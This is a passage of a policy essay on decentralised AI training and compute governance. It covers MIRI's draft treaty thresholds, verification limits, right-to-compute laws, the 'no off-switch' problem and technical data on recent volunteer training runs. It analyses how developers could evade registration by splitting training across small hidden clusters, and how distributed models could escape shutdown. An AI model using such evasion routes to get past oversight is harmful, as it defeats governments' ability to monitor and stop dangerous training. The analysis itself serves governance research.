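At that speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already difficult to find. Even so, Scher and colleagues think governments might have to reduce the limit to eight.

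The same 16 chips would need about 200 years to reach California's threshold, which makes the draft's limit look excessively cautious. The treaty commentary and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argue that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes, that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, and that a low limit leaves a margin for better algorithms that need less computation.

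The calculation is less favorable for post-training. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach the 10²³ limit in about 73 days, so one small, unregistered cluster could make a prohibited improvement to an existing model without using a distributed network.

### The second test, on memory

A developer could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP sooner by running several exempt clusters together. Rahman (2026), who also works at MIRI, simulates this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* He models a well-funded organisation that hides data-centre chips at many small sites, not volunteers with gaming PCs. Each site stays within the 16-H100 limit and has an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection. Rahman estimates that two such sites could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within about two years, using $1.6 million of hardware, and that 34 sites could reach 10²⁵ FLOP for about $31 million.

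The original draft measured clusters only by speed, which left a loophole. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are slightly slower in total than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. In the simplest kind of low-communication training, every site holds a full copy of the model, so more memory allows a larger model. A developer short of memory can train a small model for much longer than is efficient, or divide a larger one among sites that must keep sending intermediate results over the internet, but both options waste computation.

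Rahman therefore proposes also requiring registration for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. By his estimate, this would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality, and a violation at 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more, or about $46 million. MIRI claimed in an earlier post that the cost would nearly double. Neither increase would deter a government or a large company. The extra sites matter more, because the developer would have to buy more equipment and trust more people to keep the project secret.

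MIRI has added the memory test to its draft. Rahman expects it to leave out ordinary research workstations with four to eight GPUs and servers with 640 gigabytes of memory, such as those with eight H100s. But a newer server with eight B200s has over 1,400 gigabytes and the speed of about 18 H100s, so it would exceed both limits. Covenant AI expected each peer to supply at least that much, so every peer would have been a covered cluster on its own. Rahman estimates that training Covenant's model took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the run would also have needed approval.

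The test is less clear about gaming cards. Rahman counts only high-bandwidth memory, which is found on data-centre chips, and so exempts rendering farms that use ordinary graphics memory. The treaty text refers to "accelerator memory", which could include both kinds. A large rendering farm with older gaming cards might have to register under the treaty's wording but not under Rahman's, so negotiators would need to settle the definition.

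### Checking thousands of small sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, so that inspectors do not have to depend on any one method. One layer uses the chip itself, for example to keep a secure record of its work. Others use equipment outside the chip, such as taps on network cables and sensors that measure power use. The remaining layers rely on people, through whistleblowing and, as Rahman notes, conventional intelligence work.

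Equipment outside the chip suits a data centre, where a small team can install it and guard it against tampering. Installing and guarding it in thousands of homes or rented offices would be impractical, and the authorities would first have to find those sites. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job to check that the developer described it honestly, but a secret network would not declare its jobs.

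*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that physical inspections could start immediately but require access to the site. On-chip reporting could cover far more sites because nobody would have to visit them, but most existing chips lack the necessary functions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research concedes that indirect methods are hard to make reliable against someone determined to cheat, especially as distributed training improves.

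Whistleblowing needs no new technology and becomes more useful as a secret operation grows. A company with hundreds of hidden sites must pay people to install and repair the machines, and any of those workers could report it. Volunteers maintain their own computers and may believe in the project, so they have less reason to come forward. But it would be hard to keep investigators out of a network that recruits openly.

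The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year, far too few to search thousands of sites, although evidence from one site might expose the others. The main weakness is that every inspection needs the unanimous approval of an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

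### Adoption, intrusion and rival countries

No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist. They present the draft as a long-term goal and suggest starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information between the United States and China. Small clusters would be registered only in the later stages, so the proposal would do little about volunteer networks in the near term. In 2026, company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and some AI company staff called for slowing AI development, which suggests growing support for the draft's basic concern. However, Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and coordination on the pace of development are much weaker than a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

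The inspections would be intrusive. Foreign officials would see companies' training code and data, and governments would interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already accept constant supervision of dangerous industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site. They also argue that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might control a superintelligence. Their precedents support inspecting data centres much more strongly than checking what people run on computers at home, which the rule on linked homes might require.

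Another objection is that if some countries stopped, their rivals would continue. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They propose denying AI chips to countries that stay out, and imposing sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, the draft treaty permits sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence. That threat is more credible against a data centre than against a network spread across hundreds of apartment blocks, where an attack would endanger the neighbours. Countries could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable their covered clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

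### How algorithmic progress loosens the limit

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. People could then train it on 16 H100s in a week, without registering the chips or asking permission.

This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". The technical body would also test models trained under supervision to see whether the limits were still low enough. Its director could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

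Research restrictions would slow algorithmic progress but not stop it. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50 per cent a year under the treaty. At that rate, they would make up the hundredfold gap between the two limits in about 11 years, but the halt might have to last for decades. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits, which could eventually cover the consumer computers that Scher and colleagues want to leave alone.

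## The case for leaving personal computing free

Opponents of these controls object to setting any limits because the limits could be lowered until they apply to home computers. They want governments to punish people who do harm with a computer and leave everyone else free to run what they like. They argue that owners should decide what their computers run, that pooled GPUs could offset the power of a few large companies, that volunteers produce valuable public science, and that nobody can control AI training without controlling almost all computing.

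### The owner's right to decide

In a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. A general-purpose computer can run any program, so a manufacturer that wants to block one kind has to add software that watches the owner and overrides the owner's instructions. Doctorow was speaking mainly about copyright, but he expected other industries to ask for similar controls. His point fits graphics cards well. Games and AI training use the same kind of multiplication, so a card that blocked training would have to monitor what its owner was doing with it.

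Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a US policy group, make a similar case in terms of property and permission. *Right to Compute Explained* gives the example of a family told that their home server is too powerful to run without special approval. Barkley and Chinault argue that the state has no business intervening, because the family has harmed nobody. Someone who used the same server for fraud would still be guilty of fraud. Keith Ammon, a Republican legislator in New Hampshire, compares computing to speech. He wants the law to protect combinations of logic gates, the simple circuits that make up a processor, much as the First Amendment protects the alphabet, according to Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*.

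No American law comes close to regulating that family's server. Barkley and Chinault cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and accept that its thresholds were meant only for the largest developers. They object to the precedent, because a government that may set one threshold can later lower it. MIRI's draft treaty lends some support to this fear, since its limits start far below today's legal thresholds and would have to keep falling. Barkley and Chinault are less convincing when they warn that states are considering licences for training above a threshold. They name no current bill that would do this, and the California and New York acts do not require developers to get approval before training.

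### A counterweight to the largest companies

Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argues that a few companies are becoming an oligopoly in the most capable models. He thinks the market tends towards one winner because customers can switch easily and the best model is better at everything. Long, who runs Pluralis, the company behind the Agora run, wants to build an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor so that people would always have access to a model that no company controls.

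*Democratizing AI*, by the start-up Nous Research, makes the same complaint and adds that a closed company decides which values its models follow. Nous Research's answer is Psyche, a network that trains language models on underused hardware around the world. A program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, tracks the participants and moves each training run from one stage to the next. Nous Research calls the network "censorship-resistant", although it plans to start with a test network that only approved participants can join.

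Privacy is another argument for leaving personal computing free. People and companies hold large amounts of data that they will not give to an AI developer, such as conversations and recordings from cars or security cameras. Kryś and colleagues point out that a decentralised network could train on such data without moving it off the owner's machines. They think this may give decentralised training an advantage, and that countries could cooperate on a model while each kept its data within its borders.

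Nous Research and Pluralis both stand to profit if governments leave such networks alone. Kryś and colleagues report that Nous had raised $50 million and Pluralis $7.6 million by 2025. Their financial interest does not make their arguments wrong, but the phrase "publicly owned" deserves some scrutiny. No contributor to the Agora run ended up with a complete copy of the model, because Pluralis kept the first and last layers.

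Paying contributors could also bring concentration back. Long does not expect goodwill alone to supply enough computing power. He points to Bitcoin, whose miners used an estimated 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022 because the network paid them. But industrial companies with warehouses full of specialised machines now do most Bitcoin mining. Similar companies could come to dominate a training network that pays by the amount of computation, and Covenant AI already expected at least eight B200 GPUs from each peer.

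Defenders of small networks as a counterweight must also explain how these networks can be strong enough to matter but too weak to need rules. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead. The best answer is that a model can be a useful alternative without matching the leaders, provided nobody can withdraw it or change its behaviour without the user's agreement. Companies such as DeepSeek already offer such models by publishing their weights. If those companies stopped, which Kryś and colleagues consider possible, volunteer networks would become much more important.

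### What volunteers have achieved

Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices before the COVID-19 pandemic and over a million within months of its start. Zimmerman and colleagues reported in *Nature Chemistry* in 2021 that the volunteers had simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of movement in the virus's proteins, a very long time for simulations in which each step covers a few millionths of a billionth of a second. Few laboratories could have paid for that much computing. The simulations predicted that the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, opens much wider than experiments had shown, and that the virus's proteins have more than 50 hidden pockets where a drug might attach. These predictions were not treatments, but the researchers published the data for anyone to use.

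Volunteers have made discoveries in other fields too. Einstein@Home, a BOINC project, searches telescope data for pulsars, which are dense, spinning remains of stars. In 2010 it announced a new pulsar, found using the computers of a couple in Iowa and a user in Germany.

Leela Chess Zero is probably the most successful AI system that volunteers have helped to train. The project began in 2018 as an open version of AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers' GPUs have played hundreds of millions of games and sent the records to a central server, which trains the network on them and sends out an improved version for the next round. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, by 53.5 points to 46.5 in the final of a major computer championship.

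MLC@Home, the BOINC project that trained small neural networks, had a more academic purpose. Its founder, John Clemens, used volunteers' computers to train thousands of networks on carefully controlled data. He found that a small change in the training data left a recognisable trace in the weights. Researchers might use such traces to detect that somebody had tampered with a model, even if it performed normally in tests.

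All these projects divide their work into pieces that computers can do separately, and none comes near the thresholds in current law. They are good evidence against a badly drafted rule, such as a treaty definition that treats a protein-folding network as a covered cluster. But they do little to settle whether volunteers should be free to pretrain a large language model, because a government could restrict that without restricting the chess games and pulsar searches.

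### Mueller's argument about general-purpose computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that a government could separate AI from other computing. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that "AI" is a loose label for what people do with computers, networks, data and software that they also use for everything else, so there is no separate technology to regulate. A government that wanted to control AI development as a whole would therefore need power over the entire digital economy. Mueller would rather governments regulate particular uses, such as a medical device or a hiring tool, under the law for that field.

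The rule on linked homes in MIRI's draft supports his argument most clearly, because inspectors could hardly apply it without looking at what people run on their computers.

The argument is much weaker against rules for the largest clusters. A building with 30,000 H100s is easy to distinguish from a family's computer, even though both contain general-purpose chips. Governments already make similar distinctions for chemicals, many of which have both ordinary and dangerous uses, by regulating large quantities more strictly. Mueller's objection would become stronger again if better algorithms made small amounts of computing dangerous. But the danger would then have grown along with the intrusion, and a government would have to weigh the two.

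### Montana's right-to-compute law

Some American states have tried to turn the owner's claim into law, and Montana was the first to succeed. Governor Greg Gianforte signed its bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the state to restrict the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws that limit basic rights. The government's interest must be in protecting the public and of the highest order, and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act defines computational resources very broadly, to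 include hardware, algorithms, networks and cryptography.

The act names four interests that qualify:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing nuisances from data centres, such as noise

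None of these involves a dangerous model, but the list is open-ended. A state lawyer could argue that stopping people from training a model that helps make biological weapons is at least as important as stopping noise. The lawyer would still have to prove that the restriction was necessary.

Montana's legislators also dropped a safeguard. The bill's original title referred to shutdown capabilities for AI-controlled infrastructure, but the final act requires only a risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system. Some supporters seem to have missed the change. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) praises Montana for requiring a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, neither of which is in the enacted text.

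### Other states

No other state appears to have passed such a law by late 2026. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts model bills for state legislators, included a Right to Compute Act in the AI proposals described in Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted five right-to-compute proposals in four states by late April, most of them based on ALEC's model. LSSC, which campaigns for the powers of local government, objects that most of these bills would make it very hard for a town to restrict AI.

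New Hampshire came closest. Its House passed a bill in March 2026, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it went to "interim study" and did not become law. Earlier, a committee voted 17–0 against a proposed amendment to the state constitution, and the House rejected it on 7 January 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6*.

An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. The bills in South Carolina and Virginia had also not become law when LSSC made its count.

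Ohio's bill and Montana's act restrain different bodies. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but explicitly excludes the legislature. Ohio's legislators could therefore pass their own compute threshold the following year without meeting the test.

Montana's act does cover state laws, but it is an ordinary statute that a later legislature can override. Its supporters' best hope is the opening section, which bases the right on the property and free-expression clauses of the Montana constitution. If the state's courts agreed, later legislators could not simply repeal the right. But the courts need not agree, and a constitutional amendment like the one New Hampshire rejected would be much more secure.

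### What such a law could block

A right-to-compute law would stop very few of the controls discussed so far. It restrains only governments, so Nvidia could still put conditions in its licences and Salad could still refuse a customer. Montana's act also could not exempt a developer from duties that properly apply under the laws of California, New York or the European Union.

Montana's Right to Compute Act also cannot override federal controls. Export rules, the Chip Security Act and identity checks by cloud companies are matters for Congress or federal agencies, and the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. A treaty that the United States had ratified and put into effect would also override state law. In 2009 Montana passed a law to exempt guns made and kept in the state from federal regulation, and federal courts held it invalid. The Right to Compute Act avoids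 that conflict by stating that it does not preempt federal law.

The federal government may do more than the states to limit state rules on AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 was meant to discourage such rules, though it named some categories that the federal government should leave alone. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) lists child safety and "AI compute and data center infrastructure" among them. It is unclear whether a right to compute would fall into the second category.

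A right-to-compute law matters most when a state agency or a town wants to restrict what people do with their own machines. Suppose a Montana county required residents to register any computer with more than two GPUs. The county would probably lose in court, because it could hardly show that the rule was necessary. A public university in Montana could still keep training software off its laboratory computers, since it owns them. It would have a weaker legal case for banning students from running the software on their own PCs in a dormitory.

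The act's wording leaves it unclear whether volunteer training is protected. The act protects only "lawful purposes", so a state might argue that a training run loses protection once a law prohibits it. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would make the right almost meaningless. The act also defines a government action as one that restricts the "common or intended use" of a computer by its owner or the owner's invitees. A project that runs its software with the owner's permission might count as an invitee, but it is debatable whether helping to train a language model is a common or intended use of a gaming card.

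### A model with no off-switch

The hardest problem for supporters of open networks is that no single party could stop a model that thousands of people had trained together. Long himself named this problem in his December 2024 paper, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. His earlier essay had left discussion of the effect on AI safety to later posts. Kryś and colleagues credit the decentralised AI community with recognising the problem but see no clear solution so far.

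Each contributor can switch off their own GPU, but this does not stop the run. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the remaining machines reorganise, accept replacements and carry on. Psyche does pause a run if the number of participants falls below a minimum. To trigger this pause, an authority would have to persuade or force a large share of the participants to leave at the same time, and the run could resume when enough others joined.

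The problem gets worse once training is finished if people can download the weights. Nobody can recall an ordinary open model either, but Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users still takes specialised hardware, most of it in data centres where a government can intervene. A peer-to-peer network that also ran the finished model would remove that point of control. They consider the problem more serious for AI agents, which can act without waiting for a person's instructions.

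A design like Pluralis' could in principle do better. If no participant holds the whole model, the model works only while every layer is running. Pluralis could have switched the model off during the Agora run, but only because it controlled part of the network itself. It would lose that ability if it achieved the full decentralisation that Long wants.

Long argues that such networks would still be safer overall than today's closed companies, because outsiders could see what was happening, many people would share in the decisions, and access would be wider. Openness would help outsiders notice a dangerous project, but they would also need a way to act on it. Shared decision-making provides one only if most participants want to stop.

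### Whether the owner's right covers a joint model

The right to use one's own machine is a strong reason to let people join and leave a network, but a much weaker reason to let the network release whatever it produces. Suppose ten thousand people each contribute one GPU to training a model that can write working attacks on hospital software. No single GPU could have produced that model, and the hospitals never agreed to the risk. Similarly, people may spend their savings as they wish, but when thousands of them pool their money in a company, it has duties that no individual shareholder has.

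Putting the duties on the project would be consistent with the owner's right. Its organisers could be required to test the model before release, while members remained free to run anything else on their computers. Barkley and Chinault want governments to regulate harmful conduct, and knowingly helping to release a dangerous model could reasonably count as harmful conduct. If a project had no organiser, the government would have to pursue the contributors or tolerate the project, and pursuing them would bring back some of the monitoring that Doctorow and Mueller warn about.

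Requiring proof of harm before any restriction may mean waiting until the model is finished, which is too late if nobody can then switch it off. An earlier restriction would rest partly on forecasts, and a court applying Montana's test might find that forecasts do not make it "demonstrably necessary". Open training runs partly solve this problem. Psyche's participants, for example, can save a copy of the model to Hugging Face's public website at the end of each stage of training. A government could test those copies and get evidence about that particular model before training ended.

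## Whether volunteer networks can train powerful models

A model that no one can shut down is a serious danger only if it is capable enough to do serious harm. Covenant AI's training run, the largest of its kind when it finished in March 2026, used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train a frontier model. Engineers have found ways to work around slow home connections, though these make training less efficient. Gathering enough hardware is harder, but this is much less of a problem for a network that improves an existing model than for one that trains a model from scratch.

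### Why a home connection is too slow

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) illustrates the problem with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Suppose home computers trained it in the way a data centre might, each holding a full copy of the model and exchanging a 32-bit correction for every weight after each step. Each machine has to send a full set of corrections and receive one, so a single exchange involves

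2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits.

At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, machines training DeepSeek-V3 would need about eight days for each exchange of updates. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million. With one exchange per batch, that means roughly 235,000 exchanges, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. The largest model that machines could synchronise in ten minutes over the same connection has about 600 million parameters.

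### How networks reduce the traffic

The simplest remedy is to let machines train alone for longer between exchanges, as in DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Their copies of the model drift apart, so the result differs slightly from that of ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of copies grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 copies, the network would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. This is a long extrapolation from a handful of machines, so the true figure could be quite different.

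Machines can also make each update smaller. They can round every correction from 32 bits to 8, which cuts the traffic to a quarter, and send only the largest corrections. Each machine records what it left out and adds it to later updates, so most of the information eventually arrives. Covenant AI's version, SparseLoCo, sends 64 of every 4,096 corrections and rounds each to 2 bits. Lidin and colleagues report that this made the updates more than 146 times smaller. The machines exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so total traffic was over 4,000 times lower than if they had sent full corrections at every step.

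The loss of quality from compression is difficult to isolate. Epoch AI considers it modest, partly because INTELLECT-1, which used both local steps and 8-bit updates, has about the same overall capability score as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of computation. This comparison is weak evidence because INTELLECT-1 is a general model, while Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming.

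Neither remedy helps if the model does not fit on the machine. The weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs several times more memory. A high-end gaming card has only 24 or 32 gigabytes. Pluralis therefore splits the model across GPUs. Each GPU holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results (activations) to a GPU that holds the next layers.

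Splitting a model across machines solves the memory problem but requires them to exchange data at every step. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters, where each transfer between machines carries some 563 megabits of activations for a passage of about 4,000 tokens. At 100 megabits per second, each transfer takes about 5.6 seconds. If each of the model's 32 layers is on a different machine, one pass through them takes about three minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of passes.

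Pluralis deals with this by changing the model's design. It restricts the activations so that a machine can send a much shorter list of numbers, from which the next machine can reconstruct the activations exactly. This makes each transfer about 100 times smaller and reduces the transfer time from five seconds to 0.05 seconds.

Splitting a model across machines should become easier in one respect as models grow. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the work each machine does, so the machines spend less of their time waiting. However, a larger model may have to be split into more pieces to fit on the same cards, and each extra piece adds a delay. In the Agora run, the network was 63 per cent as efficient as a data-centre cluster.

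### What the networks have trained

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the approximate size of each run. For the two main runs of 2026, the sums are:

Pluralis-8B: 6 × 8.6 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

Covenant-72B: 6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
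| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much computation, and Pluralis-8B nearly 400 times as much, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest models for which Epoch AI had estimates at the end of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B and 19,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

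INTELLECT-1 showed that machines on different continents could train a model of useful size together. Up to 14 participants contributed at once, each with eight H100s. They trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates, so the GPUs were calculating roughly 82 per cent of the time.

Covenant AI did considerably better with a model seven times the size. In each round, its peers trained for 20 minutes and exchanged updates in about 70 seconds, over connections no faster than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The GPUs were therefore busy for 94.5 per cent of the time, but this figure doesn't account for unused updates. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the project used updates from only 16.9, so almost a third of the submissions contributed nothing to the model. Some of this surplus was deliberate,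 to keep spare peers ready to replace any that dropped out.

Seventeen peers with eight B200s each have only 136 GPUs in total, which a mid-sized company could rent. The run provides little evidence about what gamers' computers could do.

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two that companies had trained in data centres. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 and LLM360's K2, with 65 billion parameters, scored 65.5. Covenant-72B was a few points behind both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. After fine-tuning, its chat version beat K2's on difficult mathematics problems but did much worse on school-level ones, scoring 63.9 per cent against K2's 79. Covenant-72B roughly matched a good open model from 2023, which is an achievement for this kind of training but far behind the frontier in 2026.

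Consilience, which approved participants trained on Nous Research's Psyche network, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU in the same comparison, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The version tested had used about 60 per cent as much computation as Covenant-72B, so the amount of computation used in training can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

### The test on gaming cards

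Pluralis-8B is the best evidence about consumer hardware. Pluralis required each contributor to have a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards made up 55 per cent of the 330 nodes. Most of the others were L40S data-centre cards or expensive workstation cards.

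About 60 contributors were connected at any time, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures over the run. When a large group left at once, the model's progress suffered but recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

The 63 per cent efficiency figure means that the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of its GPUs' theoretical speed as a cluster of H100s training a Llama model of similar size. Home computers alone might not do as well, because Pluralis supplied much of the hardware. The first and last stages, which ran entirely on Pluralis machines, had about 30 per cent of the network's theoretical speed. Pluralis also ran four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were about as fast as the contributors' machines, Pluralis supplied nearly half of the network's theoretical speed.

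Avraham and colleagues also report that the model learned almost as well as in a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run used the same compressed design and averaging method, and covered less than half as many steps. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little damage, but it does not measure how much the compression itself hurt learning.

At the pace of this run, a network would need more than 40 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Pluralis could have admitted more people, since applications came from 612 internet addresses and only 208 were admitted. But adding machines also causes problems. Pluralis chose not to add machines to the last stage, although it was the slowest, because more copies would have drifted further apart. In tests with a smaller model, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines completed each round of averaging.

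The number of participants is also a poor guide to how much computation a network does. Pluralis' earlier model, Node0-7.5B, used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, according to Snewin, yet the Agora run did about 16 times as much computation with far fewer GPUs. Pluralis-13B was bigger than either, but Pluralis describes it as a test of new software, and it was trained on about an eighth as many tokens as Pluralis-8B.

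### Whether the networks will catch up

Epoch AI calculates that the largest decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold from 2020 to the end of 2025, or about 20 times a year. Frontier runs were growing about five times a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to prevent volunteer networks from training powerful models. It estimates that stronger compression could allow a run with 64 times the computation of INTELLECT-1, and that exchanging updates while the GPUs keep working could multiply that by four, to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many of the techniques have never been tried together at that scale, and Epoch AI expects some of them to fail.

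The main doubt is whether volunteer networks can find enough hardware. Epoch AI thinks their rapid growth could last another three to six years, and concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Even with the same computing power as a data centre, a network would produce a weaker model because slow connections make training less efficient.

The runs of 2026 support that conclusion and suggest that the growth rate of 20 times a year may be too high. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 16 months earlier. That is growth of about five times a year, the same as at the frontier, and at that rate the gap would never close. At 20 times a year, a run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2026. Networks of mostly consumer GPUs have grown faster, going from Node0-7.5B to Pluralis-8B in less than a year, but they started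 from a much lower level. Two or three runs are too few to establish a new trend, and one well-funded project could change the growth rate.

The gap between decentralised models and the frontier matters less to a government worried about a particular level of ability. If the computation used in decentralised runs grew fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028, or in spring 2027 if it grew twentyfold a year. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with the same computation. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI expects decentralised models to remain behind the frontier, but not very far behind.

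### What Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest about scale

The world has plenty of AI hardware outside the largest data centres. Epoch AI counts about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in total, and the biggest site has less than 2 per cent of them. Nobody knows how much of the rest its owners would lend, so Epoch AI looks at how much earlier networks attracted.

Folding@home reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network that kept up that speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

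This figure is optimistic because computers training a model together have to wait for each other far more than computers simulating proteins. Many of the volunteers also had older cards or slower connections than Pluralis would accept. The peak came during the pandemic, when people had an unusually good reason to volunteer, and they may not be as enthusiastic about training a language model for 100 days.

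Drifting copies would make training much less efficient at that size. If each of Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs could hold its own copy of the model, Epoch AI's trend for DiLoCo would imply that the network needed about 12 times as much computation as a data centre. The network's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be equivalent to less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre. In practice, several cards would share each copy, which would reduce this loss but add the overhead of splitting the model. However, today's gaming cards are much faster than those of 2020, and AI training can use less precise arithmetic, which GPUs perform more quickly.

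Even with these deductions, Folding@home was large compared with current training networks. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B imply that Covenant AI's network ran at about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and Folding@home's peak was about 35 times as fast. Epoch AI gives the network's speed as 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but this is probably closer to the theoretical speed of the hardware, since the entire run would have taken only about six days at that rate.

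A comparison with Bitcoin gives a much higher estimate. Epoch AI calculates that Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment. Their specialised machines cannot train AI models, but the same money would pay for a data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison shows how much investment a network can attract by paying its participants, but it is weaker evidence about volunteers, because most of that investment came from companies that mine for profit.

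Payment can also attract hardware that does nothing useful. Pearl is a blockchain whose promoters said it turned cryptocurrency mining into AI work. According to a research preprint reported by Tom's Hardware, it ran the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090-class cards on random calculations and produced no useful AI output. If so, its raw speed was several times Folding@home's peak. A training network has to check that participants are improving the model before it pays them, as Covenant AI's validator did, and those checks matter more as rewards grow.

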